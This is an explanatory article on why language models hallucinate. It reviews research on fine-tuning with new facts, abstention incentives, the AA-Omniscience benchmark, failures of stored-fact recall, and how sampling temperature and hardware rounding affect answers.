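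Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the cause is a general habit of making things up, in which case any unknown facts should do similar damage. They invented places and taught the model which country each one was in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. Learning a million places with realistic names reduced its accuracy on real places by 39 points, but learning places with random codes never reduced it by more than 4 points, even at that scale.

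They also created names that were partly realistic and partly code. With 10,000 new facts, the losses were:

| Type of name | Similarity to real cities inside the base model | Loss of accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |
| One fragment replaced with code | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Two fragments replaced with code | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 points |

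Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model's memory as a set of links between vectors, which are lists of numbers. Each subject, such as Milan, has a vector *k*, and each answer, such as Italy, has a vector *u*. When the model learns a new fact about subject *j*, the score of answer *y* for an old subject *h* changes by approximately

η × ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

Here η is the learning rate, *u_a* is the vector for the new fact's answer, and *ū* is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The angle brackets measure how much two vectors point in the same direction. If Bergadena and Milan have similar vectors, teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also increases the score of "Greece" for Milan. A random code's vector is much less similar to Milan's, so learning it changes little. The equation predicts which new facts will do more damage, but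 not exactly how much.

Interference between similar names may not be the only cause of hallucinations after fine-tuning. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier research in which newly learned answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

The experiment by Kaplan and colleagues also doesn't rule out a learned habit of guessing. They measured accuracy on questions the model could once answer, but a habit of guessing would show up mainly on questions it could never answer. Gekhman and colleagues also had evidence about those questions. They took a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to that half with "I don't know". The resulting model declined to answer 41% of the test questions and got 61.8% of the rest right. A model trained on the original answers attempted every question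 and got 43% right.

The new labels reduced wrong answers from 57% to about 22% of all questions, and right answers from 43% to about 36%. Both models were fine-tuned on the same questions, so the difference in how readily they guess must have come from the answers they were trained on.

Developers can also prevent much of the forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues tested self-distillation, which penalizes the model for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of itself. This reduced the forgetting from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. They also tested updating only the model's attention layers, which carry information between tokens. The model learned to answer in the required format and kept its old knowledge, but it learned only about 1% of the new facts. Mixing old facts into the new data works less well, and prevented only part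 of the damage in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025).

The effect was also smaller with more realistic data. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses, its accuracy on known facts ended 2.6 points below the base model's, but with self-distillation it ended 3.1 points above. Gekhman and colleagues note that Meta chose examples for Llama 3's instruction tuning to fit what the model had learned in pretraining.

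### Reinforcement learning and reasoning models

Reinforcement learning can remove some falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which training on human or AI preferences reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. These are easier to remove than many other errors because a grader can recognize a well-known myth. A grader who doesn't know a stranger's birthday can't tell whether a plausible date is wrong, and may prefer it to "I don't know".

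Reasoning models, which generate thinking before the final answer, are a more recent test. Developers train them largely with reinforcement learning, often rewarding correct final answers. If abstaining earns no reward, the arithmetic above applies directly to training as well as to the leaderboard.

Kalai and colleagues tested four reasoning models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) with stated scoring rules. The models abstained more as the penalty for an error rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four had average scores below zero, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to everything. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9.

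The models were therefore overconfident even when the prompt removed the incentive to guess. Training may have made guessing a habit, or the models may have been poor at judging which of their answers were right. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, and it did not compare the models with versions without reasoning training.

Models trained to reason can still abstain. For example, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer about half of the SimpleQA questions, while o4-mini declined almost none.

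### How AA-Omniscience counts hallucinations

Recent models differ even more on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. In October 2026 the company released version 1.1, which drops questions that had become too easy.

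Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This formula leaves out right answers, so the rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to answer correctly, not how often it is wrong overall. A model can lower its rate by replacing wrong answers with "I don't know", even if it learns nothing new.

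In the November 2026 results, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, both 4%. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Carbon's 4.2% was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of questions correctly. Carbon therefore answered at most 2.3% of all questions wrongly (4.2% of the remaining 55%).

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is the percentage of questions answered right minus the percentage answered wrong, so Fable answered about 12% wrong. Its hallucination rate is roughly 57%, because wrong answers make up 12 of the 21 percentage points it did not get right.

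| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | About 12% | About 9% | About 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, if 45% right | 45% | 2.3% | 52.7% | 4.2% | About 43 |
| Hypothetical model that always abstains | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Hypothetical model that never abstains | 99% | 1% | 0 | 100% | 98 |

Which of the two real models is more reliable depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Fable has the higher net score, which uses a penalty of 1 per error. With a penalty of 4, which suits someone who wants answers only above 80% confidence, the same results would give Fable about 31 points and Carbon at least 36.

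A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion weights, comes third at 8%. In an earlier version of the results, Artificial Analysis listed the similarly small MiniCPM5-1B first, at 1%, which means that almost all of that model's responses that were not correct must have been partial answers or abstentions.

The rates have fallen sharply among the top-ranked models. When the test appeared in November 2025, the leading models had net scores only slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, the same as for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Artificial Analysis later gave Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy as 56%, which implies that it answered about 39% of all questions incorrectly. The change in the questions makes the comparison with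 Gemini 4 Carbon inexact, but it is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Greater knowledge alone is also unlikely to explain the fall from 88% to 4%. A model that knows more facts fails fewer questions, but it could still guess on almost all of the ones it can't get right. For the rate to fall this far, the model has to give far fewer wrong answers to those questions, usually by declining them. Google could have achieved this through post-training or by adding a check at inference time, but it isn't possible to tell which from the scores.

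### Is post-training a separate cause?

The strongest evidence that fine-tuning can add hallucinations comes from experiments that compare copies of one base model that differ only in their fine-tuning. Pretraining cannot account for the difference, because the copies share it. The copies also make mistakes about facts that the base model could reliably state, and gaps in the training data do not explain those mistakes.

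Pretraining leaves gaps where a model never learned a fact, and post-training affects whether the model fills them with guesses. Another result from Kalai and colleagues suggests how separate the gaps and the guessing are. They ran o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, first with the plain questions and then with a rule that only correct answers earned credit and an instruction to make their best guess.

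| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When both models had to guess, they performed almost equally. GPT-5-mini's much lower error rate on the plain questions therefore came from declining to answer, not from knowing many more of the facts. The questions it declined were mostly ones it would have got wrong, since guessing added about ten wrong answers for every extra right one. OpenAI changed more than post-training between the two models, so the comparison cannot prove that post-training caused the difference. However, Gekhman and colleagues produced a similar shift with supervised fine-tuning when they changed the labels on unknown facts.

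Instructing GPT-5-mini to guess nearly quadrupled its errors without changing its weights. Whatever training had taught the model about when to abstain was a default that a short addition to the prompt could override.

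## Does the model hold the right answer when it gives a wrong one?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. The answer is Oasis, but the chatbot names another band. It may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it and failed to produce it. The wrong answer looks the same either way, but the remedies differ. If the fact is not in the weights, the problem began in pretraining, and the developer needs more data, a larger model or a search tool. If the fact is in the weights, later training, a different prompt or some reasoning before the answer may be enough for the model to produce it.

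In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) conclude that the strongest models they tested store nearly all the facts in question, and that most of these models' remaining errors are failures of recall. How far that conclusion holds depends on the definitions of storing and knowing a fact.

### How WikiProfile separates storage from recall

Calderon and colleagues built a test called WikiProfile from 2,150 facts in the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, which developers very probably include in pretraining. They wrote ten questions about each fact and gave them to 13 models.

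One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. Calderon and colleagues test whether a model has encoded this by giving it the Wikipedia text up to Paterson's name and having it continue. In another version, they replace the unfinished sentence with a question about the bassist. Both tasks resemble the context in which the fact would have appeared in pretraining. They switch thinking off so that the model has less chance to work out the answer from other facts.

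To test recall, they remove the surrounding text and ask four questions. Two of them ask, in different words, which bassist formed Love and Money with the three musicians. The other two are reversed, and ask which band Paterson formed with them. The models answer all four with and without thinking. (The remaining four questions are multiple-choice versions.)

Each model answers every question eight times at a temperature of 1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro grades the answers. A model passes a question if it gives more right answers than wrong ones. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two encoding tasks, and as known if it passes all four recall questions. This gives five possible profiles for each fact:

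| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No, even with thinking | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
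| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

GPT-5 encoded 95% of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro 98%. Without thinking, GPT-5 failed to recall about 34% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and Gemini 3 Pro about 26%. Thinking reduced these failures to 12% for GPT-5 and 11% for Gemini 3 Pro. Even then, encoded facts made up about three-quarters of those GPT-5 could not state correctly, and nearly nine-tenths of those Gemini 3 Pro could not.

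As Google's Gemma models grew from 1 billion to 27 billion weights, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23%, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that scaling improves encoding more than recall. But a model can only fail to recall facts that it has encoded, so a larger model has more facts it could fail to recall. As a share of encoded facts, recall without thinking also improved a great deal, from about 6% in the smallest Gemma to about 47% in the largest.

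The high encoding figures apply to fairly prominent facts, so they don't conflict with the singleton-rate bound, which concerns facts that appear only once in the training data. A model could encode 98% of the facts in WikiProfile and still not encode an obscure person's birthday.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

Recall fails more often for rare facts than for popular ones. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. But of the facts it had encoded, it recalled only 63.3% of the rare ones without thinking, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. These results suggest that large models store many rare facts but have trouble producing them, whereas researchers had usually attributed errors about such facts to a lack of capacity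 to store them.

Models also do worse when a question reverses the order in which the text states a fact. Earlier researchers called this the reversal curse, because a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often cannot answer a question about B. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and both reversed questions for 74%.

Calderon and colleagues argue against the explanation that training stores the link in only one direction. In the multiple-choice format, nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. The researchers reason that a model that can pick out the right answer must have stored the link in both directions.

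This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model can also reach the right option by eliminating the others. For example, one of the three wrong options in the reversed question about Paterson is Friends Again, which appears in the question as the other musicians' former band.

Thinking helps most where direct recall is weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by about 20 points and of popular facts by about 11. It also reduced GPT-5's disadvantage on reversed questions from 9 points to 2.

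### How much of the gap comes from the definitions?

Part of the gap between encoding and knowledge is built into the test. A model needs to pass only one of two tasks to encode a fact, but has to pass all four questions to know it. Suppose a model passes any single task or question on 95% of popular facts and 85% of rare ones, and that its successes are independent. It would then score as follows:

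| | Popular facts | Rare facts |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded (passes at least one of two) | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| Known (passes all four) | 81.5% | 52.2% |

The recall questions are no harder for this imaginary model than the encoding tasks, yet it appears to have a serious recall problem, especially with rare facts. The example exaggerates the effect, since a model that passes one wording of a question will usually pass the other. But it shows that the rules alone can produce the pattern.

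GPT-5 recalled about 65% of its encoded facts when it had to pass all four questions, but 83% when it had to pass only the two direct ones, so the requirement to answer in both directions accounts for about half of the apparent gap. Both encoding tasks ask for the bassist and never for the band, so passing them doesn't show that the model stored the fact in a form that would let it answer the reversed question.

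The encoding tasks also provide many more cues. The Wikipedia passage gives the band's style, city, year of formation and other members before it reaches Paterson's name. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that a model should not be able to guess from such a passage. Even so, "encoded" means only that the model can produce a fact with a lot of help.

They also checked other pass marks, up to 99% of answers correct, and reached the same conclusions, so the choice of 50% is not responsible for the gap. However, these checks still used the one-of-two and all-of-four rules.

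The definitions do not fully explain these results. GPT-5 still failed at least one direct question on 17% of its encoded facts. By thinking, models trained to think also recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts they couldn't recall directly, but less than 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. The encoding tasks predict well which facts thinking can recover, so they probably measure something real.

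### Why does thinking help with simple facts?

Thinking helps models answer questions that don't require several steps of reasoning, such as where Oasis first played. Models trained to think also became more consistent when they did so, getting more questions right on nearly every attempt. Calderon and colleagues therefore conclude that the benefit in these models doesn't come mainly from more varied answers, which would make one of them more likely to be right by luck. The models may instead infer the answer from related facts. This can't be ruled out, but it would not require the model to have encoded the answer, and thinking helped much less with facts that the models had not encoded.

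Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied the effect more directly by using models whose thinking can be switched on and off, so the stored facts were the same in both conditions. In one experiment they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. This filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, another set of short factual questions.

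Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the filler's length matters. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model uses the extra tokens for computation before it answers. On the SimpleQA questions, the benefit declined once the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

Filler never worked as well as real thinking, which often included facts related to the question. To test whether those facts mattered, Gekhman and colleagues extracted them, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with thinking switched off. These facts produced most of the improvement that thinking had. A model that has just written about Oasis's early days in Manchester may therefore be more likely to produce the name of the club.

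But the model writes these helpful facts itself, and some of them are false. Gekhman and colleagues checked every one with a search-equipped model and found that thinking containing false facts was substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer. In a simulation, they improved accuracy by favoring attempts whose intermediate facts were all correct.

### Answers that a model can recognize but not produce

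WikiProfile treats models as black boxes. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked inside three smaller models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, for what they call hidden knowledge. They asked roughly 1,700 questions of four kinds: who someone's spouse is, which company made a product, which label a musician records for, and who wrote a book. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question at a temperature of 1.

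Gekhman and colleagues define a model's knowledge of a fact by pairing right answers with wrong ones and taking the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. The result depends on the scoring method. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer, or of calling it true when asked to check it. For an internal score, they trained a simple classifier to judge answers from the model's hidden states, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. The internal score measured more knowledge than any external one, by an average of 40% in relative terms. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

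One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus from Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine with the same code. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" 1.2%, and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. Gemma's probabilities of generating each answer ranked only three of eight right–wrong pairs correctly. The classifier ranked all eight correctly, with "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" ahead of every wrong answer.

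On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. When Gekhman and colleagues added the right answer to the list, the classifier ranked it above every wrong one on 9% of all questions. They count these as facts that the model knows perfectly but almost never states.

The experiment shows that the hidden states contain information about the right answer that the output probabilities don't reflect, but "knows" is a strong word for this. The classifier learned from other questions which patterns of hidden states tend to go with right answers, and the language model doesn't have that help when it generates text. Ranking a list that already contains the answer is also easier than coming up with it, just as a person may recognize a name in a list but be unable to recall it.

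That information is hard to use. Accuracy rose from 21.2% at temperature zero to only 23.7% when the classifier chose among the 1,000 sampled answers. It would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among them. Drawing more samples therefore does little to recover facts that these models almost never produce.

### When the right answer loses to another token

A model can also give the right answer a good deal of probability and still output a wrong one. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, studied this at the point where a model begins its answer. The same answer can start in several ways, and the model assigns each one a separate probability. They add these together to get the probability mass on the correct concept:

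P_mass = sum of the probabilities of every token that begins an accepted form of the answer

In their example, the answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral, and the model's probabilities for the first token include:

| First token | Begins | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Saint | The right answer | 0.244 |
| C | The right answer | 0.131 |
| St | The right answer | 0.115 |
| Other accepted forms | The right answer | 0.011 |
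| Mos | Moscow | 0.312 |

The right answer has a total probability of 0.501, well ahead of Moscow. But at temperature zero the model picks the single most likely token, which is "Mos", so it gives the wrong answer.

Yeom and colleagues call an error a commitment failure if P_mass is at least 0.2. They tested models from the Qwen and Llama families on 3,000 short factual questions each. In instruction-tuned models, commitment failures rose from 16% of errors in the smallest model to 47% in the largest. These percentages depend on the threshold, but the rise with size appeared at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.4.

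| Model | Commitment failures as a share of errors, instruction-tuned | Commitment failures as a share of errors, base | Errors that began with a wrong token despite P_mass of at least 0.2, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 16% | 18% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3B | 28% | 27% | 7.6% |
| Llama 8B | 33% | 27% | 8.8% |
| Llama 70B | 47% | 40% | 10.2% |
| Qwen 72B | 41% | 42% | 6.0% |

The last column matters because only about 20% of commitment failures resemble the Saint Basil's example. In the other 80%, the model picked a token that begins the right answer, then continued incorrectly. For example, if the answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine", this counts as a commitment failure because "Adam" had a high probability. But that probability may have come entirely from the singer Adam Levine, in which case the model never favored the right answer. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge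 that P_mass can't be used to distinguish this case from one in which the model did favor Adam Smith.

Many of these errors share at least two tokens with the right answer, including around 80% of those from the two largest instruction-tuned models. Some may not be errors, because the grading required an exact match with a list of accepted answers and could have missed a correct answer in another form.

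The safer figure is therefore the 6–10% of errors in the largest models that began with a wrong token. Even this may be too high, because "Saint" and "C" also begin many other answers, such as Saint Petersburg. Also, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.25 and a wrong one 0.6 can hardly be said to know the right answer and output the wrong one by accident.

### What instruction tuning changes

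Yeom and colleagues attribute the rise in commitment failures to instruction tuning, which they say makes larger models commit more sharply to one answer, but their results only partly support this. Commitment failures also became more common with size in Llama's base models, rising from 18% to 40% of errors, so instruction tuning can't be the main cause of the trend. Qwen's 72B base model also had about the same rate as its instruction-tuned version.

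Instruction tuning seems to affect how confident the errors are. Among errors that began with a wrong token, the average probability of that token rose with model size in the instruction-tuned models, from 0.31 to 0.57 in Qwen and from 0.33 to 0.49 in Llama. It stayed near 0.3 in most of the base models. Instruction tuning also makes right answers more confident, so a user cannot rely on confidence to tell right answers from errors.

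This also limits what a better decoding rule could achieve. In large instruction-tuned models, nearly all of the right answer's probability is usually on one spelling already, and the wrong token has more. Adding the probabilities of different spellings together before choosing can correct an error when the right answer's probability is divided among them, as with Saint Basil's. Yeom and colleagues tried a version that groups likely tokens by meaning. It corrected about 6% of the wrong first tokens in the 70B and 72B base models, but only about 2% in the instruction-tuned ones.

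### Confident errors about known facts

Other experiments start with questions that a model can answer and then look for prompts that make it fail. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly on every repeated attempt, then put them into two longer contexts. In one, the user asked for help with a big school project. In the other, a weaker student called Bob answered a smarter student called Alice in a test, and the prompt included deliberate spelling mistakes. Each context contained one worked example with a correct answer.

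The models now got some of the questions wrong. Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the difference between that probability and the next most likely token's, and how much sampled answers varied in meaning. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. In 10% to 40% of the errors, the model's certainty was above the threshold.

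These confident errors recurred across contexts more often than chance would predict. For Llama on one set of trivia questions, 27% of the confident errors that occurred in either context occurred in both, compared with less than 4% for randomly chosen errors. *HACK* (2025), a later study that classifies hallucinations by knowledge and certainty, also found that confident errors about known facts form a consistent group.

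The story about Bob may prompt wrong answers because a weaker student would plausibly make mistakes. The school project gives no similar reason to expect them. In both cases, the same weights produced the right answer to the plain question and the wrong answer in the new context, so the change of context must have triggered the error.

Training still affects the probability a model assigns to these errors. In the school-project context, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. This fits the sharper commitments Yeom and colleagues observed.

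### Recognizing a name without knowing the answer

Researchers at Anthropic found in 2025 that a model can go wrong by misjudging whether it has the information to answer. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku's features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts. One group of features makes the model more likely to say that it can't answer. These features are active by default when a user asks a question, but features for familiar people or topics suppress them.

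When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the features for a familiar name suppressed the refusal, and the model answered "Basketball". When they asked about Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model, it declined to answer. They then activated the features for known answers, and the model named an apparently random sport for Batkin.

The model made a similar error without any interference. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he did not write. The features for known names were weakly active, although the model did not seem to have learned any of his papers well enough to name one. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model eventually declined to answer.

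The Karpathy error resembles the guessing described in the previous section, with familiarity as the trigger. It is not a recall failure in the WikiProfile sense, since there is no evidence that the model had encoded a correct title. The researchers tested only a few prompts in one model, and they often had to change the features by much more than they normally vary. They think they have found only part of the mechanism.

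### Why a recall failure is not simply an inference failure

A recall failure happens at inference, and thinking or a better prompt can often repair it. But the failure can still come from training, which affects which facts a model can recall and how easily. Similarly, someone who has practiced flashcards only from English to French may struggle to go from French to English in an exam. Extra time might help, but the difficulty comes from how they studied.

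In WikiProfile, models recall facts less well when the facts are rare or when the question reverses the order of the text. Recall therefore depends on how the facts are likely to have appeared in the pretraining data. Calderon and colleagues suggest that developers could improve recall during pretraining, for instance by adding questions and answers to the training text.

Whether thinking helps may also depend on training. Thinking made answers more reliable for the GPT-5 models and most of the Gemini models, all of which were trained to think. The Gemma models had no such training and were only prompted to think. Thinking made them more likely to give the right answer at least once in eight attempts, but less likely to give it consistently. The two groups also differ in size and data, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the training.

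A more direct test is to train one model and compare its recall before and after. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, did this with GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. They gave it trivia questions from a set called TriviaQA and used reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers. Its accuracy then changed as follows:

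| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (new questions) | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.1% |

The model had no access to documents or a search engine, and the test questions differed from the training questions. It probably didn't learn many of the answers during this training, so most of the improvement likely comes from better access to facts already in its weights. But the model got no reward for abstaining, so some of the improvement could also come from more frequent guessing.

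Ma and Hewitt could not find a clear improvement in the quality of the model's thinking, but it often reached the right answer sooner. The prompt was the same before and after the weights changed, so the gain must have come from that change.

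## Why does the same prompt give different answers, and does that make them false?

The same prompt gives different answers because chatbots usually pick each token partly at random. Even without that randomness, rounding in the hardware can change which token scores highest. Neither makes an answer false by itself. Random sampling can only pick a wrong token if the model gave that token some probability, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time. But one badly chosen token can lead to further errors, and disagreement between answers is often a sign of hallucination.

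### Choosing a token at random

A model's raw output is a score for every token in its vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, explain how software turns these scores into a choice. A function called softmax converts the score *z* of token *i* into a probability:

p_i = e^(z_i/T) ÷ (sum of e^(z_j/T) over all tokens j)

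*T* is the temperature. Suppose a model is completing "The capital of Australia is", and only three tokens have a real chance:

| Token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 3 | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| Sydney | 2 | 24.5% | 11.7% |
| Melbourne | 1 | 9.0% | 1.6% |

To sample at a temperature of 1, the computer generates a number between 0 and 1. It outputs "Canberra" if the number is below 0.665, "Sydney" if it is between 0.665 and 0.91, and "Melbourne" otherwise. The numbers come from a formula with a starting value called a seed, so reusing the seed gives the same draws if nothing else has changed.

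Greedy decoding, which is what a temperature of zero means in practice, skips the draw and outputs the most likely token, "Canberra". Nucleus sampling, or top-p, draws only from the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a set level. With a level of 90% and a temperature of 1, it drops Melbourne and keeps Canberra and Sydney, whose probabilities rise to 73% and 27%. Sydney, a false answer, becomes slightly more likely because the rule removes tokens based on their probability, regardless of whether they are true.

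Lowering the temperature cannot correct what is missing or wrong in the weights, so *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a paper on industrial uses of language models, does not treat it as a remedy for hallucination.

### When does a lower temperature make answers more accurate?

Suppose each question has two plausible answers. The model gives the likelier one a probability of *q*, and the likelier one is right on a share *r* of the questions. Greedy decoding is then right *r* of the time, and sampling is right

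r × q + (1 − r) × (1 − q)

of the time. Greedy decoding does better if *r* is above one half, and worse if it is below. With *q* at 0.6, a well-calibrated model (*r* = 0.6) scores 60% with greedy decoding and 52% with sampling. On harder questions, where the likelier answer is right only 30% of the time, greedy decoding scores 30% and sampling 46%. As *q* approaches 1 the temperature stops mattering, because sampling almost always picks the same answer as greedy decoding.

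Temperature had little effect on overall accuracy in recent tests of factual recall. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested four models on 1,094 questions on which reputable sources disagree, such as whether Frederick Douglass was born in 1817 or 1818. Between temperatures of 0 and 1, the share of questions on which a model gave every accepted value changed by less than half a percentage point, and the share it got entirely wrong changed by at most 1.4 points. Individual answers may have changed more, since gains on some questions can cancel losses on others.

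Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, found that some smaller models lost over 60% of their accuracy as the temperature rose from 0.2 to 2. But they had kept only questions that each model answered correctly at temperature zero, so accuracy could only fall. That suits their aim of measuring how firmly a model holds the facts it can state, but it doesn't show that sampling makes models less accurate overall. For example, suppose a model answers 100 two-answer questions, giving the likelier answer a probability *q* of 0.6 each time, and the likelier answer is right on half of them. Greedy decoding gets 50 right, and so does sampling on average. But on the 50 questions that greedy decoding got right, sampling averages only 30 correct answers.

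A low temperature helps most when an answer needs many correct tokens in a row. If each of 50 tokens has a 2% chance of a bad draw, only about 36% of answers will have none. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) tested whether nested expressions survive a round trip through Microsoft's Phi-4 model. Accuracy fell from 35.7% at temperature 0 to 13.9% at temperature 1. It fell from 34.6% to 12.7% for expressions nested five levels deep, but stayed between 53% and 63% at every temperature tested for those nested two levels deep.

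*Scrouting* (2026), which trained a model to search a code repository for the files that a task requires, found that greedy decoding did much worse than sampling. On 450 tasks, greedy decoding found the right files at a rate of 0.11, compared with 0.31 for a single draw at a temperature of 0.9. The model reported a result on only 21% of tasks with greedy decoding, compared with 72% when sampling. When it did report a result, its average recall was higher with greedy decoding, at 0.52 against 0.43. Sampling raised the overall rate mostly by making the model more likely to report a result. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong result would do, as with abstention on SimpleQA.

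The largest of these studies, Roig's *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), tested 35 open-weight models on questions about supplied documents, at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. Roig, who works at the company Kamiwaza AI, generated the documents from a database so that software could check every answer. Some questions were about people or things that did not appear in the documents, so any specific answer to them was a fabrication.

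Across 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, temperature zero gave the best overall accuracy in 60% and the least fabrication in 47%. These figures only weakly support Roig's conclusion that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for most models. Zero was one of four settings tested, so it would have had the least fabrication about 25% of the time if temperature made no difference. The other three settings averaged about 18% each. The differences between temperatures were also small. With the shortest documents, the best and worst temperatures for a given model typically differed by about 2 points in overall accuracy, while the best and worst models differed by more than 70.

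Roig has stronger evidence for a different problem at temperature zero. With long documents, some models repeated text until they reached the length limit. Llama 3.1 8B did this on 14% of questions at temperature zero and on 2% at temperature 1. For GLM 4.7, the rates were 2.6% and 0.05%. Once a repeated phrase becomes the most likely continuation, greedy decoding keeps producing it, but a random draw may break the loop.

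The effect of temperature also depends on the model. In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), most models' answers stayed about equally close to the reference answers from temperature 0 to 1, but those of the older Falcon-7B became clearly worse on one dataset. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) measured hallucination in a small model that answers questions about images. The rate was still 34% with greedy decoding, the best rule tested, compared with 35% and 38% with two sampling rules that discard unlikely tokens.

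### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Rounding in the hardware can make answers vary even with greedy decoding. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) explains how.

Computers store most of a model's numbers with a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of addition can affect the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000 and rounds 1,004 to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. In one of He's demonstrations, adding the same eight numbers in different orders gave 102 different totals.

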